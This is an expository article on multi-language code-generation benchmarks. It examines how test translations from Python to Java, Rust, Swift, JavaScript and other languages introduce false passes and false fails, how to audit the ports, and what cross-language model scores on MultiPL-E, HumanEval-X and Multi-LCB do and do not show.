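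Athiwaratkun and colleagues found a larger effect in Ruby, whose signatures can look very similar to Python's. On MBXP, their translation of MBPP, the 16-billion-parameter CodeGen solved 3.5% of the Ruby problems, but 16.5% when the prompt began with three correct Ruby functions. The examples may have taught the model some Ruby as well as identifying the language, but either way 3.5% is a poor measure of what it could do in Ruby.

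### What later models have changed

HumanEval's Python problems are now too easy to separate good models. *Multi-LLM Orchestration for High-Quality Code Generation* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested three models from 2024 and early 2025 on 164 HumanEval problems in Python and Rust, using HumanEval-X, a hand-written translation.

| Model | Python | Rust | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.1% | 69.5% | 25.6 points |
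| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 94.5% | 79.3% | 15.2 points |
| Grok 3 | 93.3% | 83.5% | 9.8 points |

Codex scored 45.9% in Python and over 40% in Rust, a gap of less than six points. The newer models score far higher in both languages, but their gaps between Python and Rust are wider. The comparison with Codex is rough because the Rust tests come from different translations. The three newer models were run on the same tests, however, and their ranking in Rust is the reverse of their ranking in Python. GPT-4o failed only 8 problems in Python and 50 in Rust, so nearly all the information about differences between models now comes from the Rust tests.

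Weaker skill in Rust may not explain the whole 25.6-point gap. Contamination could favour Python here, as in Aider's set, because HumanEval's Python solutions had been public for years. Some of the Rust ports may also be faulty. Chen and colleagues built a system that hands each problem around five models until one produces a program that passes the tests, and it still left about 14 of the 164 Rust problems unsolved. Those problems could be hard or broken, and we can't tell which from the scores.

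Codex, CodeGen and InCoder continued the text they were given, which suits a prompt that ends after a function's signature. Most newer models are designed to follow instructions, and version 0.5.0 of MultiPL-E added instruction prompts. The maintainers have also added languages, including OCaml, MATLAB, Elixir and Lean.

### Other ways to translate the same problems

Athiwaratkun and colleagues, at Amazon's AWS AI Labs, developed nearly the same method at the same time. Their converter rewrites the prompts and tests of MBPP and HumanEval for 12 languages besides Python, and also leaves out the function bodies. It infers types from the values in the tests, and chooses the more general type if an argument is a whole number in one test and a decimal in another.

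This keeps the conversion simple but loses some detail. MBXP turns tuples into lists in every language, even those that have tuples. Cassano and colleagues object that it uses vague types, such as Object in Java, where MultiPL-E would use a precise optional type. They also object that MBXP shows the model some of the tests it is later scored on. In Athiwaratkun and colleagues' own illustration, the prompt for a function that computes binomial coefficients includes an example that is also the first test.

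MBXP has the advantage of including solutions in the target languages. Athiwaratkun and colleagues had a model write up to 10,000 programs per problem, sometimes with the Python solution in the prompt, and kept programs that passed the translated tests. This gave them a solution for 96% of the problems in JavaScript and 93% in Java and PHP. Each solution proves that at least one program can pass the tests, though the tests may still accept wrong programs. The team also asked experts to review the Java and JavaScript versions. In the final round, the reviewers found ambiguities in the original problems but no faults caused by the conversion.

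Nobody reviewed the other languages as closely, and at least one set of scores looks wrong. On the translated HumanEval, the 7.1-billion-parameter version of BLOOM, a general-purpose model, scored 8% in Python and 34% in Scala. A fault in the Scala tests or the harness is a more likely explanation than the model being that much better at Scala.

BabelCode, a third converter, addresses part of this problem. *Measuring The Impact Of Programming Language Distribution* (2023) explains that BabelCode records the result of every test, while MBXP's assertions stop at the first failure. BabelCode also allows for rounding when it compares decimal results, and has its own tests for the code it generates. Those tests exposed many language-specific quirks that a naive translation gets wrong.

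The team behind the CodeGeeX model built HumanEval-X by rewriting HumanEval's prompts, solutions and tests by hand in C++, Java, JavaScript and Go, according to *A Survey of Neural Code Intelligence* (2024). With the Python originals, that makes 820 problems, and the version that Chen and colleagues used also includes Rust. A person can choose the natural type for each argument and notice when a test no longer makes sense. The handwritten solutions also allow a direct check that each port works. However, each added language requires 164 new handwritten versions, while MultiPL-E needs only one more compiler of perhaps a hundred lines.

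A mistake in translating by hand usually affects one problem, while a wrong rule in a compiler affects every problem that uses the rule. Because those problems are all in the same language, the error can look exactly like a weakness of the model in that language. But correcting the rule fixes all those problems at once.

The choice of translation can change the apparent language effect, as results for the 16-billion-parameter CodeGen suggest. *CodeGeeX* (2023), which introduced HumanEval-X, reported that the model scored 19.2% in Python and 15.0% in Java, a gap of 4.3 points before rounding. On Athiwaratkun and colleagues' automatic translation of the same problems, it scored 17.1% and 16.2%, a gap of 0.9 points. Part of the discrepancy probably comes from sampling, because Athiwaratkun and colleagues sampled only one program per problem, and one problem is worth 0.6 points. But the two Java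 versions also have different prompts and tests, and we can't separate these causes using the published scores.

*HumanEval-XL* (2024) also varies the human language of the description, covering 23 natural languages and 12 programming languages. Its construction borrows from back-translation, in which a translator turns a text into another language and back, then compares the result with the original to find lost meaning. Evaluators can use the benchmark to pose the same Python problem in different human languages and see how much a model's score depends on English. However, translating the descriptions as well as the code can introduce more errors, and a comparison of programming languages alone needs only one well-checked description in English.

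## Checking that the tests ask the same thing in every language

CodeGen's gap between Python and Java depended on which translation of HumanEval was used. Finding out which translation is more faithful requires checking the tests. Test-translation fidelity is the degree to which translated tests accept and reject the same behaviour as the original tests. It can fail in two ways: a test can reject a correct program, which Harbor calls a false fail, or accept a wrong one, which it calls a false pass. A false fail can only lower the language's score, and a false pass can only raise it.

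False fails lower strong models' scores the most, because a test can only wrongly reject a correct program, and strong models write more of those. False passes mostly raise weak models' scores. The same faulty port can therefore make Java look hard for one model and easy for another.

Tests are often faulty before anyone translates them. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audited the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench Verified. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. Investigator agents examined these, and a researcher made the final decision, marking 200 (27.4% of the set) as broken. Software engineers, five per flagged task, marked 249 (34.1%) as broken. In one task, the instructions show a line that starts with one space, but the hidden tests require two. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, though nobody looked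 closely at the ones the filter didn't flag.

Weak tests are harder to notice. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) examined 20,375 submissions that AtCoder, a programming contest site, had accepted, and found bugs in 589 of them (about 3%). Faults like these do limited harm to a comparison when they are copied into every language, because all the scores move in the same direction, but faults added while porting the tests to one language are more damaging.

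### How a test changes in translation

Decimal numbers cause trouble because computers store most of them inexactly. The task in Problem 2 of HumanEval is to return the part of a number after the decimal point, and the obvious solution is to subtract the whole part.

```python
1.33 - 1 == 0.33                 # False: the result is 0.33000000000000007
abs((1.33 - 1) - 0.33) < 1e-6    # True
```

Titov, Smirnov and colleagues (2024) found in *Kotlin ML Pack*, a report from the software company JetBrains, that an existing Kotlin version of HumanEval rejected this solution over an error of less than 0.00000001. They blame a difference in rounding between Kotlin and Python. But both languages use the same 64-bit format for these numbers, so an overly strict comparison is more likely the cause. Athiwaratkun and colleagues, who created the Kotlin version, describe a tolerance of 0.00000001 that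 should have let the solution pass, but apparently these tests did not apply it.

Languages differ in how they round to whole numbers. Python's `round` turns 8.5 into 8, because it sends ties to the nearest even number, while Swift, C++ and JavaScript give 9. In MultiPL-E's Swift version, *SwiftEval* (Petrukha, Kurliak and Stulova, 2025) found a coding problem whose tests expect Python's answer, so a Swift programmer who follows the description will fail them.

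Whole numbers have no fixed upper limit in Python, but a Java `int` stops at 2,147,483,647.

```python
assert product([100000, 100000]) == 10000000000
```

```java
static int product(int[] xs) { ... }    // cannot return ten billion
```

No Java function with this signature can pass. If the model chooses the type, overflow is the model's mistake, and a common one. *PROBE* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) lists it among the basic errors in code that six models wrote in five languages. If a translator simply deletes the large test value, the Java tests will wrongly accept programs that overflow on inputs the description allows.

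Python's sets have no order, and a translator may turn them into arrays, which do.

```python
assert distinct("b a b") == {"a", "b"}             # any order
```

```javascript
assert.deepEqual(distinct("b a b"), ["a", "b"]);   // this order only
```

A JavaScript function that returns the words in order of appearance fails. In Go, the test result can change from run to run because Go varies the order of iteration over a map. Sorting both lists before comparing them solves this, but if the problem asks for a particular order, sorting hides wrong answers. *Measuring The Impact Of Programming Language Distribution* notes that `==` in C# doesn't compare the contents of data structures by default, which is also a problem in JavaScript.

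Translating a problem or program into another language can lose or change missing values. Petrukha and colleagues found that HumanEval-XL's Swift problems require models to return "none" where a Swift programmer would use `nil`. Translation can also merge two values into one. *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (Hassnain, 2026) describes a C library for reading comma-separated files that can distinguish an empty field from a pair of quotation marks with nothing between them. GPT-4o's Rust translation treats them as the same, and it would pass a test that didn't include both inputs.

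Text has a similar trap, because languages measure its length in different units.

```python
len("naïve")                        # 5 characters
```

```go
len("naïve")                        // 6 bytes
utf8.RuneCountInString("naïve")     // 5 characters
```

If the problem requires characters, the first Go line is wrong, but tests that contain only unaccented English won't catch the error. Hassnain found a Rust translation of the compression program bzip2 that changes every input byte of 128 or higher to 255. Accented letters use those bytes in the common UTF-8 encoding, yet the translation passed its developers' own test files. Tests can also be too strict about text. *Longtail-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for less common languages, had a task whose tests accepted only one of the two ways Elixir and Erlang programmers store text. Three patches from Anthropic's Opus passed after the benchmark's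 developers relaxed the tests.

Python functions usually report failure by raising an exception, and Go functions by returning an error value.

```python
with pytest.raises(ValueError):
    parse_age("-3")
```

```go
if _, err := parseAge("-3"); err == nil {
    t.Fatal("expected an error")
}
```

The Python test requires a particular kind of error, but the Go test accepts any error. A Java port that accepts any exception is weaker still, because a program that crashes by accident on the bad input will pass. A test that requires an exact error message can fail a correct program if the prompt never gives the message.

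Some tests never run. The Exercism setting that affected Aider's C++ exercises also confuses learners. One learner, in the forum thread *Testing C++ code on Exercism*, got the message "All tests passed" after a single assertion. Another, in *Unable to use the 'exercism test' command with C++ files in WSL*, deliberately added mistakes to the code and still passed. In JavaScript, the skipped tests are marked `xtest`, as Exercism's *Running the Tests* explains. A harness that leaves these defaults unchanged will produce false passes. Tests that don't run can also produce false failures. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a repaired version of the benchmark that OpenAI audited, mentions a test that the harness counted as failed when it hadn't run because a piece of security software was missing.

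The last common fault is a test that relies on a name or type that the prompt doesn't give. Suppose the prompt asks for a Rust function that finds a user's position in a list.

```rust
assert_eq!(find_user(&users, "Ann"), Some(3));
```

A function that returns a plain 3 is just as sensible, but the test won't compile with it. In Python, the test would compare 3 with 3 and pass, so the same gap in the prompt does more damage in Rust. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* reports 141 tasks whose tests depended on something the instructions left out. The developers repaired 119 of these and discarded 22. In another 15 tasks, the instructions contradicted the tests. The reviewers' checklist for *AutoCodeBench* (2025), a multi-language benchmark, includes mismatched names, signatures and return types.

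### What audits of translated sets have found

Petrukha and colleagues give the most detailed counts for a single language. MultiPL-E's Swift version included eight HumanEval problems that no model had ever solved. The causes included the rounding problem and a signature that uses Swift's reserved word `operator` as an argument label. About 10% of the MBPP problems had faults involving tuples. One requires a function that turns an array into a tuple, which is impossible in general because a Swift tuple has a fixed size. In HumanEval-XL, 27% of the Swift problems give an argument the type `AnyHashable`, which doesn't specify whether it is a number, a string or something else.

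Swift may be an unfavourable case because its compiler was by far the longest of MultiPL-E's 18, so we can't assume the 10% figure applies to Java or Ruby. The faults still matter beyond Swift leaderboards. *Bootstrapping Niche Multilingual Code Translation via Reinforcement Learning with Execution-Based Verifiable Supervision* (2026) uses MultiPL-E's conversion rules to build a new set in 25 languages, and any unrepaired rule will produce the same faults there.

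Petrukha and colleagues responded by writing 28 new problems for Swift. These have no Python versions, so they can't measure a language effect. Titov and colleagues at JetBrains kept the HumanEval problems and redid the Kotlin port. Most of the faults they found were in the prompts, typically a type too general for Kotlin's built-in functions, such as sorting. A competitive programmer with six years of Kotlin experience rewrote every solution and test, and a second programmer reviewed them. Redoing the port is better for comparisons with Python than writing new problems, because the problems stay the same.

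Language models now do some of the test translation. In *Beyond Translation Accuracy*, Rabbi, Saha and Yang (2026) examined Java tests that models had converted from EvalPlus, a version of HumanEval with more tests per problem. The conversion introduced errors in about 5–10% of the 164 problems. The rate fell below 1% when the prompt specified the Java types. They also found correct C programs that failed because the harness hadn't linked the maths library, and correct programs in slower languages that ran out of time under limits meant for C++. They examined only failures, so the study doesn't measure how often incorrect programs passed.

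Hand translation has its own problems. *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation* (2025) reports that some of HumanEval-X's reference solutions fail on unusual inputs, and that many of its tests don't include such inputs. The paper adapts the EvalPlus tests to C++, Java and JavaScript, leaving out cases that depend on Python's flexible types. A fair comparison with Python requires dropping the same cases from the Python tests, which would otherwise be stricter.

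*A Multi-Language Object-Oriented Programming Benchmark for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that 98% of a sample of 50 translations were equivalent to the originals, but the fault rate across all the translations could be higher. One fault in a random sample of 50 is compatible with a true fault rate of about 10%, and the researchers selected this sample rather than drawing it at random. *Explain-then-Translate* (2023) found errors in more than 25% of the test items for TransCoder, an early model for translating code. The causes were wrong reference programs and inadequate tests, including some that compared decimal numbers exactly.

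### A procedure for checking a port

No single check finds every kind of fault. Automatic checks come first in the order below, so that people don't have to read problems a computer could have rejected.

#### Run a reference solution in every language

If a correct program fails any test, the likely causes are an impossible expected value, a signature that won't compile, a missing library or a time limit that is too short. The harness should print how many tests ran, which would reveal Exercism's default of running only one test.

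Deleting the tests that fail can create a new imbalance between languages. In *Is ProgramBench Impossible?*, a forum discussion of another coding benchmark, a participant found a task that ignored 79 tests, about 10% of its total, because the reference solution failed them. If a port loses a tenth of its tests and the Python original keeps all of them, the port becomes easier to pass.

This check cannot detect weak tests. It also misses an overly strict test that the reference solution happens to satisfy, for example by returning words in the expected order. Faults that the solution shares with its tests are the most awkward. Someone who translates the rounding problem into Swift may see the reference solution fail, blame the solution and make it round the way Python does. The solution then passes, which makes the fault harder to find.

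Shared faults also arise when the expected answers come from a program. In *CodeChemist* (2025), a model writes Python programs whose outputs become tests for other languages, and most of the wrong tests came from wrong Python programs. A faithful translation of a wrong program would pass all the tests made from it. The best protection is a second solution by someone who has seen only the problem description.

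#### Run wrong solutions and compare which tests catch them

The next step is mutation testing, which means putting a known bug into each reference solution, such as `<` in place of `<=`, and checking whether the tests fail. A comparison of languages should use the same bugs in every version and compare the results bug by bug, because two test suites can each catch 80% of the bugs but miss different ones. For example, a program that returns one missing value instead of two fails the Python tests for HumanEval's problem 136 but would pass the corresponding test in MultiPL-E's R version.

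Hassnain surveyed 34 systems that use language models to translate C into Rust and found only one whose developers had tested its check on programs known to be wrong. Eleven systems had enough code available to re-test, and all eleven had faulty translations among their released output. The systems' checks had accepted 86 faulty translations, and in 81 of these cases the released check had never compared the C and Rust programs on an input that reveals the fault. In one faulty translation, a Rust function computes n² where the C original computes n(2n − 1). The two formulas agree when n is 0 or 1, so a test needs a larger number to distinguish them.

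Hassnain also planted bugs to measure how many the re-test would catch. It caught 91% of them for one system but only 20% for another, mostly because the inputs never reached the buggy code.

Tests that reject every solution would catch every planted bug, so this check is useful only after the reference solution has passed. Planted bugs may also differ from the ones models write. Some have no equivalent in another language. For example, Rust's compiler catches many mistakes with missing values before any test runs, whereas in Python a test has to catch them. And if neither the original tests nor the port includes an empty list as input, the port will look faithful even though both are weak.

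#### Review problems that every model fails in one language only

If several strong models solve a problem in Python, Java and Go but all fail it in Swift, the Swift port is worth checking. Usually only a few problems need this check. *PerfArena* (2026) ran models on programming problems in seven languages, and only 133 of the 1,287 model-problem pairs (10.3%) passed in some languages and failed in others. The paper attributes such failures to coding mistakes, timeouts in slower languages or chance in a single attempt, so it helps to run each model several times and look for problems that all of them fail in a particular language.

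Researchers have used the same idea with human languages. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) retranslated maths questions that most strong models got wrong in translation. The German version of one question had turned a discount on "every second glass" into a discount on each additional glass. Outside translation too, a task that every model fails may be broken. When Harbor assembled Harbor-Index, a 2026 collection of very difficult tasks, reviewers rejected about a third of the hardest candidates as broken.

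Reviewers then have to decide what caused each failure. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) provides workable labels: the program is wrong, the specification doesn't cover the tested behavior, the specification contradicts the test, the environment failed, or there is too little information to tell. A reviewer who claims a contradiction must quote the sentence that conflicts with the test. A problem that is fair but hard in Swift should stay in the set, since removing it would hide part of the difference between languages.

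This check misses false passes because reviewers examine only failures. It also favours whichever language gets the most repairs. If reviewers fix only false fails in Swift, Swift's score can only rise, and its gap with Python shrinks partly because of where they looked. Reading some passes as well, especially where a weak model succeeds in only one language, reduces that bias. The check can also miss faults that affect only some correct programs, such as an unstated requirement for a certain order, if one model happens to use that order.

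#### Have a fluent programmer read a sample

The reader should first see the prompt and tests without the Python original and ask whether a competent programmer could know everything the tests require. Harbor's reviewers similarly require every assertion to follow from the instructions or the environment. Someone who knows both languages should then compare the port with the original. A Swift specialist may not notice that a test has lost a case, and a Python specialist may think it normal to round 8.5 to 8, as Python does.

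If software translated the tests, the sample should include several problems that use each conversion rule, particularly the rules for tuples, missing values and decimals. Cassano and colleagues checked 23 problems by hand, but the Swift tests still had tuple faults. With a purely random sample, even if 50 problems have no faults, about 6% of the set could still be faulty.

Readers also disagree. In OpenAI's audit, the engineers' judgments overlapped in 74% of cases with the categories the agents had flagged, and the engineers were more likely to call a task broken. Having a second person read at least part of the sample shows how reliable the first reader is. Even two careful readers will probably miss a difference in the seventeenth decimal place, which only running the code reveals. Each repair to a test also requires rerunning the reference and wrong solutions, because a more lenient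 test may now accept a planted bug.

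## Using one set of input and output tests for all languages

Checking ports takes so much work because every language has its own copy of the tests. A black-box test checks only a program's inputs and outputs, so one copy works for every language. The harness runs the program, sends it text through standard input and compares what it prints with the expected answer. The harness never calls a function inside the program, so nobody has to translate signatures, types or assertions.

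Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostics*, used this approach to train models in less common languages. They had a language model rewrite MBPP's function exercises as programs that read and print text. One exercise asks for a function that identifies non-prime numbers:

```python
assert is_not_prime(2) == False
assert is_not_prime(10) == True
```

After the conversion, a program must print `False` when it reads 2 and `True` when it reads 10. The same two input and output pairs can test a program in Fortran or Lua. Adding a language takes a configuration file, usually four or five lines long, with the commands to install the language and run a program. The conversion worked for 776 of the 974 exercises.

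The expected answers still use Python's default spelling of Boolean values, `True`, whereas Java prints `true` and R prints `TRUE`. The rewritten instructions specify the required spelling, so a model that follows them can pass in any language, but its Java and R programs need extra code to produce that spelling.

### How Multi-LCB converts its problems

LiveCodeBench is a Python benchmark that collects problems from the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, along with the date of each contest. *Multi-LCB* (Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues, 2026) extends it to twelve languages: Python, C++, C#, Java, Go, Rust, JavaScript, TypeScript, Ruby, PHP, Kotlin and Scala. All 1,055 problems appear in every language.

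AtCoder and Codeforces problems already ask for a program that reads and prints text, and their tests need no changes. LeetCode asks for a function, so Ivanova and colleagues wrote a converter for its tests. Lists become numbers separated by spaces. A nested list such as `[[1, 2, 3], [4, 5, 6]]` becomes three lines, starting with the number of rows:

```
2
1 2 3
4 5 6
```

The prompt is the same in every language except for the language's name and the label on the code block. LiveCodeBench had already left out problems with several valid answers, because a comparison with one fixed output would reject the other valid answers. Ivanova and colleagues inspected about 500 tasks by hand and found none with an inconsistency caused by a feature of one language.

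Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues used the same source more cautiously. Their benchmark, Ag-LiveCodeBench-X, keeps the 499 LiveCodeBench problems that already used text input and output and drops the other 381 (43%), which avoids any risk of a faulty conversion. They used it to test Lua, Julia, R, OCaml and Fortran, none of which is in Multi-LCB. An older benchmark, xCodeEval, released by Khan and colleagues in 2023, also runs programs in many languages through one system. According to Ivanova and colleagues, it takes all its problems from Codeforces and isn't regularly updated.

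Another option is to keep LeetCode's functions and have the site test the answers. Zhang and Kothari (2025) did this in *Holistic Evaluation of State-of-the-Art LLMs for Code Generation*, giving six models 944 LeetCode problems in five languages. The prompt included a partly written class or function, and the model filled in the body. The programs never had to read input as text, so the study is a useful check on results from Multi-LCB.

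### What the models scored

Ivanova and colleagues tested open models, whose weights anyone can download, with between 7 billion and 685 billion parameters. They report 24 sets of results, including two each for two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, which were tested at low and medium reasoning effort. The main comparison uses problems published between February and May 2025 and averages pass@1 over ten runs. The reported percentages are consistent with a set of 131 problems, so each problem would be worth about 0.8 percentage points.

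The mean score was 0.482 in Python and about 0.44 in Java and C++. Most of the other languages fell between 0.33 and 0.39, and Scala was below 0.29. The patterns behind these means are very different. Scores below are percentages.

| Model | Python | Java | C# | JavaScript | TypeScript | Rust | Scala |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 71.1 | 70.4 | 57.3 | 70.5 | 70.3 | 70.5 | 54.1 |
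| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 74.0 | 73.9 | 66.5 | 67.0 | 62.5 | 47.7 | 57.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 66.3 | 67.8 | 61.6 | 64.6 | 58.9 | 63.1 | 62.3 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | 64.4 | 40.8 | 29.9 | 10.8 | 10.5 | 2.8 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 43.8 | 45.5 | 44.1 | 26.4 | 19.5 | 39.5 | 28.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 27.5 | 30.5 | 28.5 | 6.3 | 28.8 | 24.7 | 24.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 22.0 | 23.9 | 23.3 | 22.6 | 17.5 | 16.7 | 20.4 |

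Nvidia's OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B almost matches DeepSeek-R1 in Python but nearly always fails in Rust. Even with ten attempts per problem, it solved only 18% in Rust, compared with 84% in Python. A broken Rust harness can't be the whole reason, because GPT-OSS-120B does as well in Rust as in Python on the same tests. Ivanova and colleagues attribute the failures to a lack of explicit training in several languages. That seems likely, although the score doesn't indicate whether the model writes bad Rust or ignores the instruction and writes Python.

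Qwen3-235B Thinking has a milder version of the problem. It scores 47.7% in Rust on one attempt but solves 75.3% of the problems at least once in five attempts. It evidently can write Rust well enough to solve most of them but often makes mistakes.

For someone choosing a model, the changes in ranking matter more than the causes. For example, Qwen3-235B Thinking beats GPT-OSS-120B by three points in Python but loses to it by 23 in Rust and 21 in Ruby.

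### How large is Python's lead?

Ivanova and colleagues conclude that current models have a consistent bias toward Python. Their evidence includes a chart that plots each model's Python score against its average over all twelve languages, and 23 of the 24 entries score above their average in Python. The same chart for Java would show a bias toward Java, since all 24 entries beat their average there. Scala and the other weak languages lower the average, so any language near the top will look favored.

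A few models also account for most of Python's lead. Nemotron and a second Nvidia reasoning model, OpenCodeReasoning-Nemotron-1.1-32B, score about 20 points or more higher in Python than in either Java or C++. Two smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs also do much better in Python than in C++. Without these four, the mean score falls slightly to 47.2% in Python and rises to 46.3% in Java and 46.1% in C++, so Python's lead over each shrinks from about four points to about one. This shows that the typical model in this set is about as good at Java as at Python, although removing the models with large gaps was bound to shrink the average gap.

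Fourteen of the 24 entries scored higher in at least one other language than in Python. Some of that is luck, since each model has eleven other languages in which to beat its Python score. Still, the five models with the highest averages all scored between one and two points higher in C++ than in Python.

The paper's other explanations fit only some of the results. Ivanova and colleagues describe weaker results in statically typed languages, but Java and C++ are statically typed and rank second and third. They also suggest that models have seen much more Python than other code. That may be true of the worked examples used to train reasoning, which they stress, but it isn't true of public code overall. According to Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues, JavaScript makes up 17.0% of The Stack v2, the largest public collection of code for training, and Python makes up 3.6%. A shortage of JavaScript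 code can't easily explain why Qwen3-235B Instruct scores 42.4% in PHP and 26.4% in JavaScript.

### Close languages as a check on the harness

TypeScript is JavaScript with type declarations added, so a model that can solve a problem in one should usually be able to solve it in the other. A large gap between its scores in the two languages is a reason to check the test harness before drawing conclusions about the model.

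Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored 6.3% in JavaScript and 28.8% in TypeScript. The gap is too large to be noise, since the JavaScript score varied by only about a point between runs, and the gap was wider on all 1,055 problems (5.7% and 38.7%). The JavaScript harness works in general, as GPT-OSS-120B scored 70.5% with it and even Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, a smaller model from the same family, scored 22.6%. The most likely cause is therefore something the 32B model habitually does in JavaScript that this harness can't handle.

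Results at different temperatures support this. Temperature controls how random a model's output is. As Ivanova and colleagues raised it from 0.2 to 0.6 and then 1.0, the model's JavaScript score rose from 6.3% to 8.1% and 10.0%, while its TypeScript score fell from 28.8% to about 25%. With five attempts at the highest temperature, it solved 26.1% of the problems in JavaScript and 36.7% in TypeScript. More randomness would help if the model normally repeats the same mistake, because the model would then sometimes avoid it by chance, but it wouldn't help much if the model couldn't write JavaScript.

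The habit could be how the model reads input. Ivanova and colleagues ran JavaScript on Node.js and TypeScript on Deno, which offer partly different functions for reading text, so a program written for one may crash in the other. The model might also define a function and never call it, or mark its code block in a way the harness doesn't recognise.

Zhang and Kothari's results make a syntax problem less likely. They tested six models, including the same Qwen model, on LeetCode, where programs don't read their input as text. None of the six produced a compile-time error in JavaScript.

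Ivanova and colleagues found that wrong answers were the most common failure for almost every model and language, that compiled languages had more compile and type errors, and that Java, C# and Go had more runtime crashes. These patterns held across all the models, so they don't explain why one model would stand out in JavaScript.

They conclude from the wrong answers that the main obstacle is finding a correct algorithm. But a program that misreads its input can also run to the end and print a wrong answer, so wrong answers include input and output errors as well as incorrect algorithms.

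A few further tests could find the cause. The simplest is to save the model's failed JavaScript programs and run them on Deno. Another is to add a line to the prompt that shows how to read standard input in Node.js. If the score then rises to about 25%, the original 6.3% mostly measured whether the model could write that line correctly.

C# and Java make another useful pair, though they are less alike. All four GPT-OSS entries score at least five points lower in C# than in Java, and GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort scores 13 points lower. Several other models do about equally well in both. The compiler may be part of the reason. Ivanova and colleagues list .NET 8 for C# in the main text but Mono, an older system, in the appendix. Mono lacks some newer parts of the standard library, including .NET 6's priority queue, which contest programs often need. A model that writes up-to-date C# would fail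 more often on Mono than one that uses an older style.

Scala's last place may have a similar explanation. The appendix lists Scala 2.11.8, a version from 2016, and later versions changed the library for lists and other collections, which may lower the scores of models that learned newer Scala. The old version doesn't prevent good results, since DeepSeek-R1 scored 62.3% in Scala, only four points below its Python score.

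### What a shared test leaves unequal

#### Time and memory

Multi-LCB gives programs in every language six seconds per test and 4 GB of memory. These equal limits can make the task harder in slower languages. Suppose a model writes a program that compares every pair in a list of 100,000 numbers, which takes about five billion comparisons. At a billion comparisons a second, a C++ program finishes in five seconds and passes. A Python program that runs 30 times slower, the typical difference that Nanz and Furia measured, takes two and a half minutes and fails. The model therefore needs a better algorithm to pass in Python but not in C++.

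This should lower Python's score, so it can't explain Python's lead. It could partly explain why the best models do slightly better in C++.

Ivanova and colleagues found more timeouts in Java, Rust and Go, which they describe as slower languages. That description is odd for Rust and Go, whose compiled programs usually run much faster than Python or Ruby programs. The models may have written worse algorithms in Java, Rust and Go, as Ivanova and colleagues suggest. Compilation might also have used up some of the six-second limit. A full evaluation took longer in Go (12 minutes 36 seconds) than in Python (11 minutes 38 seconds), which would make sense if compiling took up much of that time.

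Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues set separate time limits for compiling and for each run, so slow compilation doesn't reduce the time a program has to run. They also stop any program that prints more than 5 MB, because a faulty program can print tens of gigabytes in 30 seconds. To allow for slow languages, a benchmark could time a reference solution in each language and set the time limit at a multiple of that time. Reporting timeouts separately, as Zhang and Kothari do, at least lets readers see how much timeouts affect the results.

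#### Reading input

Converting a function into a program adds a step that the original problem didn't have. One of Multi-LCB's LeetCode problems gives the function a list, `[3, 2, 2]`, and a number, 2. The converted input is:

```
3 2 2
2
```

Python programmers normally read one line at a time, which suits this format:

```python
energies = list(map(int, input().split()))
current = int(input())
```

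The usual C++ way of reading numbers ignores line breaks:

```cpp
while (cin >> x) energies.push_back(x);   // reads 3, 2, 2 and also the last 2
```

This loop puts the separate number into the list. A correct C++ program has to read the first line as text and then split it. Contest problems written for text input usually avoid this by giving the list's length first, but Multi-LCB's converter states a length only for nested lists. Strong models handle this, as their C++ scores show, but weaker ones may lose points on parsing that is unrelated to the problem.

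R is harder still. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues count three ways to run an R program and three sets of input and output functions, but only one portable way to read standard input. R's ordinary `print` function also puts `[1]` in front of a number, so a correct answer of 5 comes out as `[1] 5` and fails the test. Their training prompt for R therefore specifies which functions to use.

Reading and printing text is part of knowing a language, so the score should not exclude it entirely. But it is a small part, and programmers who use R for statistics or JavaScript for web pages may rarely need it. A benchmark can show every model a short, tested example of reading and printing in each language, so that the score depends more on other programming skills.

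#### A check that covers only Python

To show that the conversion adds no artificial difficulty, Ivanova and colleagues compared their Python scores with published LiveCodeBench scores for the same models. The average difference was about three points, which they attribute to natural variation. But their scores were lower in 16 of the 17 comparisons, by as much as 8.6 points. Natural variation should raise some scores and lower others, so something in their setup, perhaps the conversion of LeetCode functions, probably makes the Python tasks slightly harder.

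The comparison also doesn't cover the other eleven languages, because LiveCodeBench has no scores for them. If reading text lowers a model's score by three points in Python, where it is easy, the drop may be larger in Java or Go.

### Separating the language from the problem by training

Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues mainly aimed to improve models, but their experiment also gives evidence about competence in different programming languages. They started with Qwen3-4B, a small model that solved 34.3% of the Ag-LiveCodeBench-X problems in Python and 11% in Lua. They trained a separate copy for each of the five languages on 5,369 Codeforces problems, rewarding a program only if it passed all the tests.

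The copy trained on Lua rose to 23% in Lua, while its Python score stayed at 33.0%. If the training had mainly taught the model to solve contest problems, its Python score should have risen too, so most of the gain must have come from learning Lua itself or how to read and print text in it. The gap between the languages shrank from 23 points to 10, so practice in Lua could close at least half of it.

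The Fortran copy improved even more, from 0% to 15%. Claude Sonnet 4, a far larger model, scored 6% in Fortran. The trained model's 15% shows that correct Fortran programs can pass the tests, so Sonnet 4's low score doesn't mean the harness is broken.

The gains were smaller on MultiPL-E, which tests functions and needs no text input. The copy trained in Lua rose from 61% to 64%, and the one trained in R from 36% to 43%. Part of the improvement on Ag-LiveCodeBench-X may therefore have been in handling input and output. MultiPL-E's problems are also much easier, so the two sets of gains aren't directly comparable.

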